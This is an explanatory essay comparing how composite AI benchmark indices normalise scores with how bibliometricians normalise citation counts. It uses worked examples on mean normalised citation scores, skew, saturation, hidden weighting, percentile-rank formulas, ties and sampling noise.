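# Percentile ranks for AI benchmark scores: whether composite indices should be averaged the way citation counts are

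## How composite AI indices and citation percentiles work

A composite AI index combines an AI model's scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed tests, into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes a widely used example, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 averages scores on nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The tests range from an exam of 1,000 open questions to simulated office projects in which the model has to submit finished files.

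Index builders combine benchmarks because each one covers a narrow range of skills and eventually becomes saturated. A saturated benchmark hardly separates the leading models because they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* allows comparisons over periods longer than any one benchmark's useful life.

Researchers build on these indices. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) used the Intelligence Index to measure models' baseline ability, and reconstructed values for models that Artificial Analysis had not scored. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used Epoch's index to locate the frontier, then repeated its tests with the Intelligence Index and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Two of its findings held on every scale, while a third held with the Arena ratings but not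 with the Intelligence Index. The indices differ in their tests as well as their arithmetic, so the arithmetic alone may not explain the split. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) uses Epoch's index in a policy discussion of how AI companies might pace their work, examining its trends alongside those in pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text.

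### Why raw benchmark scores are hard to combine

The nine tests in the Intelligence Index produce different kinds of numbers. Several give the share of tasks that a model passes. One gives an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons between models' work, with one reference model fixed at 1000. Another includes a hallucination rate, where lower is better. In a simple average of an Elo of 1000 and a pass rate of 0.4, the pass rate would have almost no effect. Artificial Analysis therefore subtracts 500 from the Elo, divides by 2000 and limits the result to the range from zero to one, so that 1000 becomes 0.25 and 1500 becomes 0.5. For hallucination, it uses one minus the rate. The Elo constants are a judgement call, and a divisor of 1000 would give the reference model 0.5 for the same work.

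Even scores in the same unit may not be comparable. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and 10% on one with ten, so a score of 25% is no better than chance on the first test but above chance on the second. Grading rules also differ. One test in the Intelligence Index gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, while another gives partial credit for each objective completed but zero if the model breaks a guardrail.

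Benchmarks also differ in spread, which *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), a set of European Commission training slides on building composite indicators, lists as one reason to rescale. If models range from 20 to 80 on one benchmark and from 88 to 92 on another, the first almost entirely determines their order in a plain average, even though nobody decided to give it more weight.

Normalisation means converting scores from different tests to a common scale before combining them, and methods vary widely. HELM Capabilities, a test suite from Stanford University, skips this step and reports the plain mean of its scores, as an example record in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) shows. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model, scales each benchmark so that the best model gets 100. The leaderboard site LLM Stats uses min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest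 to the top of the scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets two chosen reference scores to 0 and 1 and allows results outside that range. Z-scores, a standard option on the Commission's list, measure how many standard deviations a score lies from the benchmark's mean. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together on one scale, the approach behind Epoch's index. A percentile rank gives only a score's position in its group, as the share of the group that it equals or exceeds.

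An invented example shows what these do to the same data. Five models take one benchmark and score 30, 50, 55, 60 and 90.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 30 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 90 |
| Best model = 100 | 33 | 56 | 61 | 67 | 100 |
| Min-max (0 to 100) | 0 | 33 | 42 | 50 | 100 |
| Z-score | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Percentile rank | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

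Model E's lead over Model D is six times D's lead over Model C. Up to rounding, every row keeps that proportion except the last, where both leads are 20 points. The European Commission slides make the same distinction between methods. Min-max, distance to a reference and z-scores preserve the shape of a distribution, while ranks and percentiles change it. The slides also warn that different methods may produce different rankings. People working with citations were the first to want a method that discards the size of a lead like Model E's.

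### How bibliometricians normalise citations

Bibliometricians, who study scientific publications statistically, often compare universities by how much other researchers cite their papers. Raw counts make the comparison unfair, partly because citation rates differ by field. Top mathematics journals have impact factors (roughly, average citations per recent article) of around 3, while those of top cell biology journals are about 30 (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015, *The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics*). Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, and letters to journals receive about a quarter of the citations of ordinary papers (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012, *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012*).

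The usual remedy is to compare each paper only with its reference set, meaning papers of the same type from the same field and year. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Mutz (2012), in *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes in the analysis of bibliometric data*, note that a paper's length and number of authors also affect citations, but reference sets ignore both. Bornmann, Marx and Barth (2013), in *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems*, advise against using papers from the same journal as the reference set, because this rewards authors for publishing in weak journals, where beating the average is easy.

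With reference sets in hand, one can compute the mean normalised citation score, or MNCS. For each paper, divide its citations by the mean for its reference set, then average these ratios over all the university's papers:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n

Here c is a paper's citation count, e is the mean count in its reference set and n is the number of papers. A value of 1 is the world average, and 2 is twice that.

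Correcting for field can change a university's rank considerably. In the Leiden Ranking, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Massachusetts Medical School averaged almost the same number of citations per paper, 14.46 and 14.37, and ranked 3rd and 4th. But medical papers attract more citations than most of what MIT publishes. On the MNCS, which adjusts for field, MIT ranked 1st with 2.17 and the medical school 50th with 1.40.

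An older indicator from the same centre at Leiden University averaged the actual and expected citations separately, then divided the first average by the second. *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time* (Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues, 2011) recounts the objection that each paper should be compared with its own reference set before any averaging. Suppose a university has one biology paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 30, and one mathematics paper with 9 citations in a field that averages 3. The old method gives 39/33, or about 1.2, while the MNCS averages the two papers' ratios and gives (1 + 3)/2, or 2. The old method gives the biology paper far more weight because biologists cite more. After the dispute, the Leiden centre adopted the MNCS.

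### The Göttingen case and the turn to percentiles

The MNCS still relies on averages, and citation counts are very skewed, with most papers getting few citations and a handful getting enormous numbers. In the 2011/2012 ranking, the University of Göttingen came 2nd in the world on the MNCS, with a score of 2.04. Waltman and colleagues traced this result to a single paper, published in January 2008, which had collected over 16,000 citations by the end of 2010. Without that paper, Göttingen would have scored 1.09 and ranked 219th.

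The median university in the ranking had published about 6,900 papers. For one paper to lift the MNCS of a university that size from 1.09 to 2.04, it would need roughly 6,500 times the average citations of its reference set. Bibliometricians worry about such papers because they do occur in citation data.

The paper had little effect on another indicator in the ranking, the share of a university's publications that belong to the most cited 10% of their reference sets. Extra citations make no difference to this share once a paper is in the top 10%. Göttingen ranked 238th on this measure. Waltman and colleagues called the MNCS's sensitivity to one paper undesirable and made the top-10% share their most important impact indicator. But the two indicators had a correlation of 0.98 across all 500 universities, and Göttingen was the only large outlier.

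Three years later, the Leiden Manifesto, a list of ten principles for using research metrics, turned this lesson into general advice. Its sixth principle recommends normalised indicators and states that "the most robust normalization method is based on percentiles". Hicks, Wouters and colleagues propose weighting each paper by its percentile in its field, for example the top 1%, 10% or 20%. They argue that one highly cited paper will then improve a university's position slightly, whereas it may move the university from the middle to the top of a ranking based on averages. They cite the Leiden Ranking paper for this, and Waltman was also an author of the Manifesto, so the principle adds little independent evidence to the Göttingen case.

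Citation indicators based on percentiles can be calculated in two different ways. The Leiden Ranking counts how many papers clear a threshold. Leydesdorff and colleagues proposed averaging the percentile ranks themselves, so that a paper in the 78th percentile counts twice as much as one in the 39th. Clarivate's *Normalized Indicators*, part of the handbook for its citation database InCites, lists both kinds of indicator, with Average Percentile alongside the shares of papers in the top 1% and top 10%. The average percentile carries over more directly to an AI index, but it is also more contested, because percentile ranks show the order of papers and not the size of the gaps between them.

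Not everyone agrees that Göttingen's 2nd place was a mistake. Donner (2022), in *Drawbacks of Normalization by Percentile Ranks in Citation Impact Studies*, replies that an indicator of high impact should reflect a paper with 16,000 citations in three years, and that a measure which barely registers it may have its own weakness. Donner adds that this depends on the indicator's purpose. That seems right to me as far as the typical paper goes. Göttingen's other papers were about as influential as the world average, so someone who wants to know about those should not be shown a score of 2.04, though someone looking for places where exceptional work happens might want to see it.

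### From universities to AI models

The problem of the index builder has the same structure, and the parts line up as follows.

| Citation analysis | AI index |
|---|---|
| A university | An AI model |
| The university's papers | The model's benchmark results |
| A paper's citation count | A score on one benchmark |
| A field | A benchmark |
| The papers of that field | The models tested on that benchmark |

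By this analogy, one extreme score could distort an AI index the way one highly cited paper distorted Göttingen's MNCS. Suppose a model scores exactly the average on eight benchmarks and 30% on a ninth, very hard one, where the average is 3%. An index built like the MNCS gives it (8 × 1 + 10)/9, which is 2. A rival that scores one and a half times the average on all nine benchmarks gets only 1.5. With percentile ranks instead of ratios, if the first model is at the 50th percentile on eight benchmarks and the 100th on the ninth, it averages about 56. A rival around the 80th percentile on all nine would then rank well above it.

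The comparison between citations and benchmarks is imperfect. Göttingen's famous paper was one among thousands, while the ninth benchmark supplies a ninth of the index's information about the model, and a tenfold lead on a very hard test may be the most important fact about that model. Reference sets also differ in size. Bornmann, Marx and Barth report that the subject sections of Chemical Abstracts, a chemistry database, averaged 11,869 papers in 2010, and that the smallest had 240. If only 20 models have taken a benchmark, overtaking one of them moves a model by five percentile points. They also warn that a paper's percentile depends on which journals the database covers, because including many little-cited local journals makes it easier for other papers to rank high. Including many small or old models on a leaderboard would have the same effect.

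At least one live leaderboard, Nemmen's personal project *LLM Rankings*, already uses percentiles. It converts each model's result on each benchmark into a percentile among all models tested on that benchmark, with 0 as the best and 1 as the worst. It then takes the median of each model's percentiles and adds a penalty for models with fewer than three benchmarks. Nemmen's post *LLM ranking* tabulates average percentiles instead. According to *Robust LLM Benchmark Aggregation*, the project draws on coding tests, human preference votes and agent tasks. Percentiles let it combine these without deciding how many percentage points of accuracy an Elo point is worth.

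Bibliometricians turned to percentiles because a few extreme values were distorting their averages, not because of that convenience. Whether an AI index should average percentile ranks or keep the distances between scores depends first on whether extreme benchmark scores distort averages in the same way.

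## Checking whether benchmark scores are skewed as citation counts are

The data behind a composite index form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A row or a column can be skewed, meaning a few values lie far to one side of the rest.

The citation argument starts from skew within the columns, which correspond to fields. In most fields a few papers collect a large part of the citations. A university's average, which is taken across a row, can be distorted if it includes one of those papers, as Göttingen's did.

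An auditor should therefore look for skew in the columns, which each show different models' scores on one benchmark, because differences within a row of raw scores mostly reflect how hard each benchmark is. A model may score 94, 18 and 89 on three benchmarks only because the second is much harder, and every other model may show the same dip.

### How unequal citations are

Bornmann (2012), in *How to analyse percentile impact data meaningfully in bibliometrics*, cites a 2011 finding by Albarrán and colleagues that between 9 and 10% of articles receive about 44% of all citations. About 70% of articles get fewer citations than the mean.

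In *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016) examined almost three million articles from 1990, 2000 and 2010. By the end of 2014, the most cited tenth of the 2010 articles had received nearly half of all citations to that year's articles. This share ranged from 40.6% in the agricultural sciences to 68.5% in the humanities. Among the 1990 articles, the top tenth had received 57.6% of citations and the less cited half under 10%. The older articles had twenty more years to be cited, which may explain part of the difference.

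### Why accuracy scores are less unequal

Most AI benchmarks report accuracy, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the models on a benchmark average 50%, the top tenth can earn at most 20% of all the points, even with perfect scores. For an average score of m percent, the limit is 1,000/m percent. In a typical field of science, the top tenth of papers receive 44% of the citations, and the top tenth of models can match that share only if the average score is below 23%.

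Real averages are often higher than that. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed 3,792 language models on the six benchmarks of the first Hugging Face leaderboard. Average scores ran from 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 73.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. At these averages, if the top tenth of models had perfect scores, they would hold 34% of the points on GSM8K and 14% on HellaSwag.

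The same limits restrict how much one benchmark can change a model's average. In a plain mean of ten benchmarks, it can change the average by at most 10 points, and only if its score goes from 0 to 100.

Normalisation can remove this protection, because dividing a score by a small average can produce an extreme value. In the earlier example of an index built like the MNCS, a score of 30% on a benchmark with an average of 3% doubled the model's result. In a plain mean of the same nine benchmarks, that 27-point lead adds only 3 points.

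If no score is negative, the ratio of a model's score to the mean cannot exceed the number of models, a limit it reaches only when every other model scores zero. With 20 models the largest possible ratio is 20, whereas a paper in a field of thousands can have thousands of times the field's average citation count. A ratio of 20 on one of ten benchmarks would still add 2 to an index whose average is 1, so a builder who divides by the mean faces the bibliometricians' problem on a smaller scale.

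### How the skew reverses as a benchmark ages

Accuracy scores can still be skewed, and the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* helps to explain why. It relates a score to a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores flatten out near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it. Real floors and ceilings may differ a little, since guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test and errors in the test can lower its ceiling.

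Suppose five models have evenly spaced capabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the slope is 1. Their scores on three benchmarks would be as follows.

| Benchmark | Scores (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (D = 3) | 1, 2, 5, 12, 27 | 9 | 5 |
| Medium (D = 0) | 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Easy (D = −3) | 73, 88, 95, 98, 99 | 91 | 95 |

On the hard benchmark, most models score near the bottom of the scale and the best one scores far above the rest, with 58% of all the points. The same models take the easy benchmark, where most score near the top of the scale and the weakest scores far below the rest. A new benchmark tends to start out like the first row of the table and end up like the last, so its skew reverses as better models arrive.

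This can happen quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues collected leaderboard data for 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best result in the original paper was 6.9%, and the top five models later scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.8% to 87.7% in about two years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading models gained 30 points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI. An index builder who checked these benchmarks' scores for skew at launch would have to check them again at every update.

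One index may also combine benchmarks at different stages. Federiakin's estimates imply a standard deviation for each benchmark's scores, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. On HellaSwag, a model could score at most 1.6 standard deviations above the mean but up to 4.5 below it. On GSM8K, the limits were 2.8 above and 1.2 below. A long tail could therefore fit below the mean on HellaSwag and above it on GSM8K, but these limits don't establish whether either benchmark had one.

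Akhtar and colleagues also tried to measure how common saturation is. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computed a saturation index of e^(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how they estimate noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. MATH-500, with a gap of one point, then gets a saturation score of 0.92, or "very high". If all 500 questions counted, the same formula would give about 0.14, or "low". When they tried using full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking of the benchmarks hardly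 changed. Their data are therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is weaker than the examples suggest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The index also covers only the top five models, so it cannot show how all the scores on a benchmark are distributed. On LiveBench, for example, the top five were about one point apart at a score of around 79%, so they were close together but well below the maximum.

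An index builder can check for skew by comparing each benchmark's mean score with its median and counting the scores near either end of the scale. For most of its single-subject indices, such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

### Scores without a ceiling

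The citation argument does apply to benchmarks that have no maximum score. The best-documented case is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers often test these programs on Atari games and rescale the scores for each game so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. A program that plays far better than people can score well above 1.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a few games could dominate the mean. In their comparison on 55 games, where a score of 1 is human level, two programs scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on all the other 54 games. On Procgen, another set of games, researchers had divided scores by those of a standard program, and the results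 again had a long upper tail. Agarwal and colleagues recommended rescaling between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead, which restores an upper limit.

They considered the median too, but a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. They prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Unlike percentile ranks, it keeps the distances between the scores that remain. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses it because programs get exceptionally high scores on a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing. The method suits a set of 26 or 55 games with several runs of each. An index with ten benchmarks would lose about half its scores, and one with three would have almost nothing left to average.

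Time horizons have no ceiling either. A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, in terms of how long the task takes a person. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the horizon grows exponentially with estimated capability:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85. The paper puts the capabilities of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so GPT-4.5 lies roughly halfway between the other two. By the formula, GPT-4.5's horizon would be 6 times GPT-4's, and GPT-5's would be 48 times as long. Min-max normalisation across the three models would give GPT-4.5 a score of 11 out of 100 for its horizon but 47 for its capability. Taking logarithms of the horizons first would restore the even spacing, though someone who wants to hand long tasks to a model may care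 about the hours themselves.

Money earned can be skewed in the same way. Suppose four models each earn $500 in a simulated business and a fifth earns $20,000. The fifth earns about 4.5 times the mean, and the others each earn about a tenth of it. If a model can also lose money, ratios to the mean may stop making sense, because the mean can be zero or negative.

### Hidden weighting by spread

For ordinary accuracy benchmarks, the differences in spread described earlier are a better reason to normalise than extreme scores are. Leading models are often so close together on one benchmark that their order in a composite index can depend on another. Stanford HAI found that on some tests of professional work, such as tax and legal reasoning, as little as 3 points separated the top 15 models. The invented scores below, also used in later sections, show how large the effect can be.

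| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 90 | 81.7 |
| Model B | 96 | 20 | 91 | 69.0 |
| Model C | 94 | 18 | 89 | 67.0 |
| Model D | 93 | 10 | 88 | 63.7 |
| Model E | 80 | 2 | 70 | 50.7 |
| Standard deviation | 5.9 | 20.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

Benchmarks 1 and 3 are old and nearly saturated, with a tail of low scores, while benchmark 2 is new and hard, with a tail of high scores. Model B beats model A by only one point each on benchmarks 1 and 3, but A leads by 40 points on benchmark 2, which puts it far ahead in the plain mean.

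Each benchmark has a nominal weight of one third. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, discuss ways to find out how much influence each part of an index really has. One is the effective weight, an older measure from psychometrics, the study of mental tests:

effective weight = covariance of (nominal weight × score) with the index / variance of the index

The effective weights add up to 1. In the table they are 16% for benchmark 1, 62% for benchmark 2 and 22% for benchmark 3. Without model E, which is far behind on all three benchmarks, benchmark 2 would have 94% of the weight.

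Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative, so it is not a true share. They prefer a measure that equals the squared correlation between a benchmark and the index when the relationship is linear. The squared correlations for the three benchmarks are 0.69, 0.85 and 0.68. Benchmark 2 still comes first, but by a much smaller margin. Model E comes last on all three benchmarks, so each benchmark alone predicts a good part of the index.

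The same thing happened in practice on the first Hugging Face leaderboard, which took a plain average of six benchmarks and so gave each a nominal weight of 16.7%. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from about 9.6 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 25.5 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Applying the effective-weight formula to Federiakin's estimates gives GSM8K a weight of about 27%, more than three times the roughly 8% for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions.

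Equalising the standard deviations removes only part of this hidden weighting, because correlated benchmarks reinforce each other. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, after rescaling all three to the same standard deviation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the squared correlations with the total are 0.66 for teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) also calls it an error to assume that standardised, equally weighted indicators contribute equally. An index with three similar coding tests and one test of medical knowledge would mostly rank models by coding, whatever scale it used.

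Hidden weighting is a reason to normalise, but not to choose percentile ranks in particular. Z-scores give every benchmark the same standard deviation, and so do percentile ranks when there are no ties. Min-max normalisation does not guarantee this, although it comes close for the five models above.

Equal spread also has a drawback. The plain mean gives benchmarks 1 and 3 little influence on the order of the top four models, which may be appropriate. If benchmark 1 has 500 questions, the one-point gap between models A and B is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 points. Stretching every benchmark to the same spread magnifies such gaps along with the real ones, so a builder should first consider dropping benchmarks on which the remaining differences are mostly noise.

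## Converting each benchmark score to a percentile rank

Once a builder has decided which benchmarks to keep, four steps turn the scores on each one into percentile ranks.

1. Fix the reference set, the list of models to rank against each other on that benchmark.
2. Sort the models by score, so that the lowest has rank 1 and the highest has rank n, the number of models. Where a lower score is better, as with a hallucination rate, reverse the order.
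3. Give models with equal scores the average of the ranks they occupy.
4. Convert each rank i to a percentile with a formula.

### Choosing a formula

The earlier example of five models used the simplest formula, i/n, which counts the models that a score equals or exceeds. It puts the middle model at 60, although two models did better and two did worse. Counting only the models that a score exceeds gives (i − 1)/n, which puts the middle model too low, at 40. In a 1914 paper on city reservoirs, Hazen published a compromise, (i − 0.5)/n, which puts the middle model at 50.

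Bornmann and colleagues treat Hazen's formula as one case of a general form:

percentile = 100 × (i − a) / (n − 2a + 1)

Hazen's version has a = 0.5. Blom proposed 0.375 for normally distributed values, and Gringorten proposed 0.44 for exponentially distributed ones. With a = 1, the scale runs from exactly 0 to 100. The formulas give the following percentile ranks for five models without ties.

| Formula | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
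|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i/n | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| (i − 1)/n | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Hazen (a = 0.5) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Gringorten (a = 0.44) | 11 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 89 |
| Blom (a = 0.375) | 12 | 31 | 50 | 69 | 88 |
| a = 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The general form is symmetric whatever the value of a, so the middle model always gets 50. Bornmann and colleagues report 50.31 for the middle of 41 papers under Blom's version because they divided by 41 instead of the 41.25 that the general form requires. The choice of a only affects how close the top model comes to 100 and the bottom model to 0. Hazen's version is widely used and easy to calculate, so all percentile ranks from here on follow it.

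A model's Hazen percentile is the percentage of models it beats plus half the percentage that have the same score, counting itself. The best of five models beats 80% of the set and is itself the other 20%, so its percentile is 80 + 10, or 90. Bornmann and Williams (2020) object in *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact* that such values are hard to interpret in sets of fewer than 100. In their example, four of 21 papers have no citations. Those four make up 19% of the set, but their Hazen percentile is 9.5.

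Bornmann and Williams prefer to report either the share of papers at or below a score or the share strictly below it. Both are easier to read than Hazen percentiles, but their averages depend on the size of the set. Among five untied models, the first measure averages 60 and the second 40, while among 1,000 models both average very close to 50. Hazen percentiles average 50 in a set of any size, which suits an index that combines benchmarks. A leaderboard can still show readers that a model beat 11 of its 14 rivals.

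### Small reference sets

Hazen's formula and i/n always differ by 50/n points. In *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators*, Waltman and Schreiber (2012) looked at seven fields that each had between 7,580 and 42,749 articles from a single year, which makes the difference less than a hundredth of a point. In a set of eight papers, however, the top paper can get 87.5, 93.75 or 100 depending on the formula, as Leydesdorff (2012) points out in *Accounting for the Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Percentile Ranks*. On a benchmark with a dozen models, i/n and Hazen's formula differ by about 4 points.

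If every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, switching between these two formulas shifts all the averages equally and doesn't change the models' order. It can change the order when models have been tested on different benchmarks. Suppose one model comes first of five on one benchmark, and another comes second of 50 on a different one. The first model is ahead under i/n, by 100 to 98, but behind under Hazen's formula, by 90 to 97. Hazen's order seems more reasonable, since the second model beat 48 others and the first beat only four.

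Percentile ranks are coarse in a small set under any formula. With a dozen models, each place in the ranking is worth 8.3 percentile points. For this reason, Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang (2013), in *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?*, left out reference sets of fewer than 100 papers, which removed 151,272 papers, or 24% of their data. Applying the same rule to an AI index would mean dropping every benchmark with scores for fewer than 100 models.

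### Ties

Short benchmarks produce many ties. A test with 30 questions allows only 31 different scores if each answer is marked right or wrong, and on a saturated test several models may get everything right.

Suppose five models score 60, 70, 90, 90 and 90. The three leaders occupy ranks 3, 4 and 5, so each gets the average rank of 4 and a percentile of 70. If each instead took the highest of the three ranks, i/n would put them all at 100. Leydesdorff and Bornmann (2011), in *Percentile Ranks and the Integrated Impact Indicator (I3)*, give the example of ten papers, nine of them uncited, where that rule puts all nine at the 90th percentile. It would also put nine models out of ten there if all nine failed a very hard test, whereas average ranks would put them at the 45th.

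Leydesdorff and Bornmann solved the problem by giving every uncited paper a percentile of zero. In an AI index, this rule would take 45 points from each of the nine models because they tied. It would also lower the benchmark's average to 9.5, whereas average ranks keep it at 50.

When tied models receive the average of their ranks, the top percentile depends on how many models share first place. A sole leader among five models gets 90, but three joint leaders get 70 each. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang consider this inappropriate and want the best paper in every set to get the same value. For benchmarks, this dependence may be an advantage, because a first place shared by three of five models is weaker evidence of exceptional ability.

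The university ranking SCImago breaks ties between papers by the prestige of the journal. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang see no good reason for this, and note that a paper that gets as many citations without a famous journal's help has arguably done better. An AI leaderboard could break ties by price, but its capability index would then partly measure price.

Ties cause a different problem for indicators that count papers above a threshold, such as the top 10%. Waltman and Schreiber imagine a field of 105 papers, of which 5 have 20 citations, 10 have 10 citations and 90 have none. The top 10% should contain 10.5 papers, but the top group is 14.3% of the field if it includes the ten papers tied at 10 citations and 4.8% if it doesn't. Their solution, fractional assignment, counts each of the ten tied papers as 0.55 of a top paper, which brings the total to 10.5.

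Fractional assignment keeps fields comparable, but a tied paper can be only partly in the top group. Bornmann and colleagues point out that researchers then can't analyse individual papers with methods for yes-or-no outcomes, such as logistic regression. An AI index might need fractional assignment if it counted how often a model reached the top 10%. With 20 models, the top 10% has two places. If one model leads and three tie for second, the three share the remaining place and each gets a third of it.

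Schreiber (2012), in *Uncertainties and Ambiguities in Percentiles and how to Avoid Them*, treats each paper as an interval on the percentile scale rather than a point. The third of five papers covers the interval from 40 to 60, half of which is in the top 50%. An average of percentile ranks needs only the midpoint of each interval, which is the paper's Hazen percentile. The same holds for a tied group if each paper in it is given the group's average rank.

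Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang proposed P100, a scale that ranks the distinct values in a set and ignores how many papers share each one. The lowest value in every set gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the others are evenly spaced between them, so ties need no special treatment. But suppose one of 12 models scores 80, one scores 85 and ten score 90. P100 gives the model that scored 85 a 50, although it outscored only one of the other 11. Its Hazen percentile is 12.5.

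P100 also has a stranger flaw, described in *From P100 to P100'* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2013), which is that a paper's score can change when papers below it become tied. If six papers have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 citations, the one with 4 gets 60. If the paper with 3 citations had only 2, there would be five distinct values instead of six, and the paper with 4 would get 50, even though it would still have more citations than the same three papers. Bornmann and Mutz proposed P100′ to fix this. It takes the number of papers with fewer citations than a given paper, as a percentage of the highest such number in the set, so the paper with 4 citations gets 60 in both cases.

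The repair fails when papers tie for first place, as models tend to do on saturated benchmarks. If the paper with 5 citations gains one and ties the leader, the highest count of lower-cited papers falls from five to four, and the percentile rank of the paper with 4 citations rises from 60 to 75. Always dividing by n − 1 would prevent this, but the joint leaders would then get 80 instead of 100.

P100 also did worse than the other percentile methods at predicting papers' long-term citations from their early ones. According to *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014), Schreiber found that P100′ behaves much like Hazen percentiles, so an index builder would gain little from the added complication.

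### How sampling noise moves a percentile

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test on which each answer is right or wrong:

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/q)

Here, s is the share of correct answers and q is the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%.

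Suppose 12 models take this test. One scores 60%, one scores 92%, and the other ten score between 78% and 82.5%, spaced half a point apart. The table shows what happens to the model with 80% if it gets a few more or fewer questions right while the others' scores stay the same.

| Correct answers | Score (%) | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | 77 | 12.5 |
| 158 | 79 | 33.3 |
| 160 | 80 | 45.8 |
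| 162 | 81 | 58.3 |
| 166 | 83 | 87.5 |

One extra point raises the model by 12.5 percentiles, and three extra points raise it by 42. Chance alone would move the score by at least three points in either direction almost three times in ten. Three extra points would add 0.3 to the model's plain mean across ten benchmarks but 4.2 to its average percentile rank, though averaging percentile ranks also tends to spread models further apart. Real scores can be even closer, as on the professional tests where 3 points separated the top 15 models.

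Miller's formula can understate the noise. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error may be much larger. Miller found it was three times as large on the reading test DROP. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with only 20. The formula also gives a perfect score an error of zero, no matter how short the test is.

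Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise, because both tend to miss the same questions. If two models score about 80% on the 200-question test, the standard error of the difference is 4 points if their results are uncorrelated and 2.8 points if the correlation is 0.5. Even with that correlation, a gap has to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

### Reporting rank intervals

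A leaderboard can report this uncertainty as a range of possible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests every pair of models for a significant difference, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In the example above, only the models scoring 60% and 92% clearly differ from the one scoring 80%, so its rank could be anywhere from 2nd to 11th and its percentile anywhere from 87.5 to 12.5.

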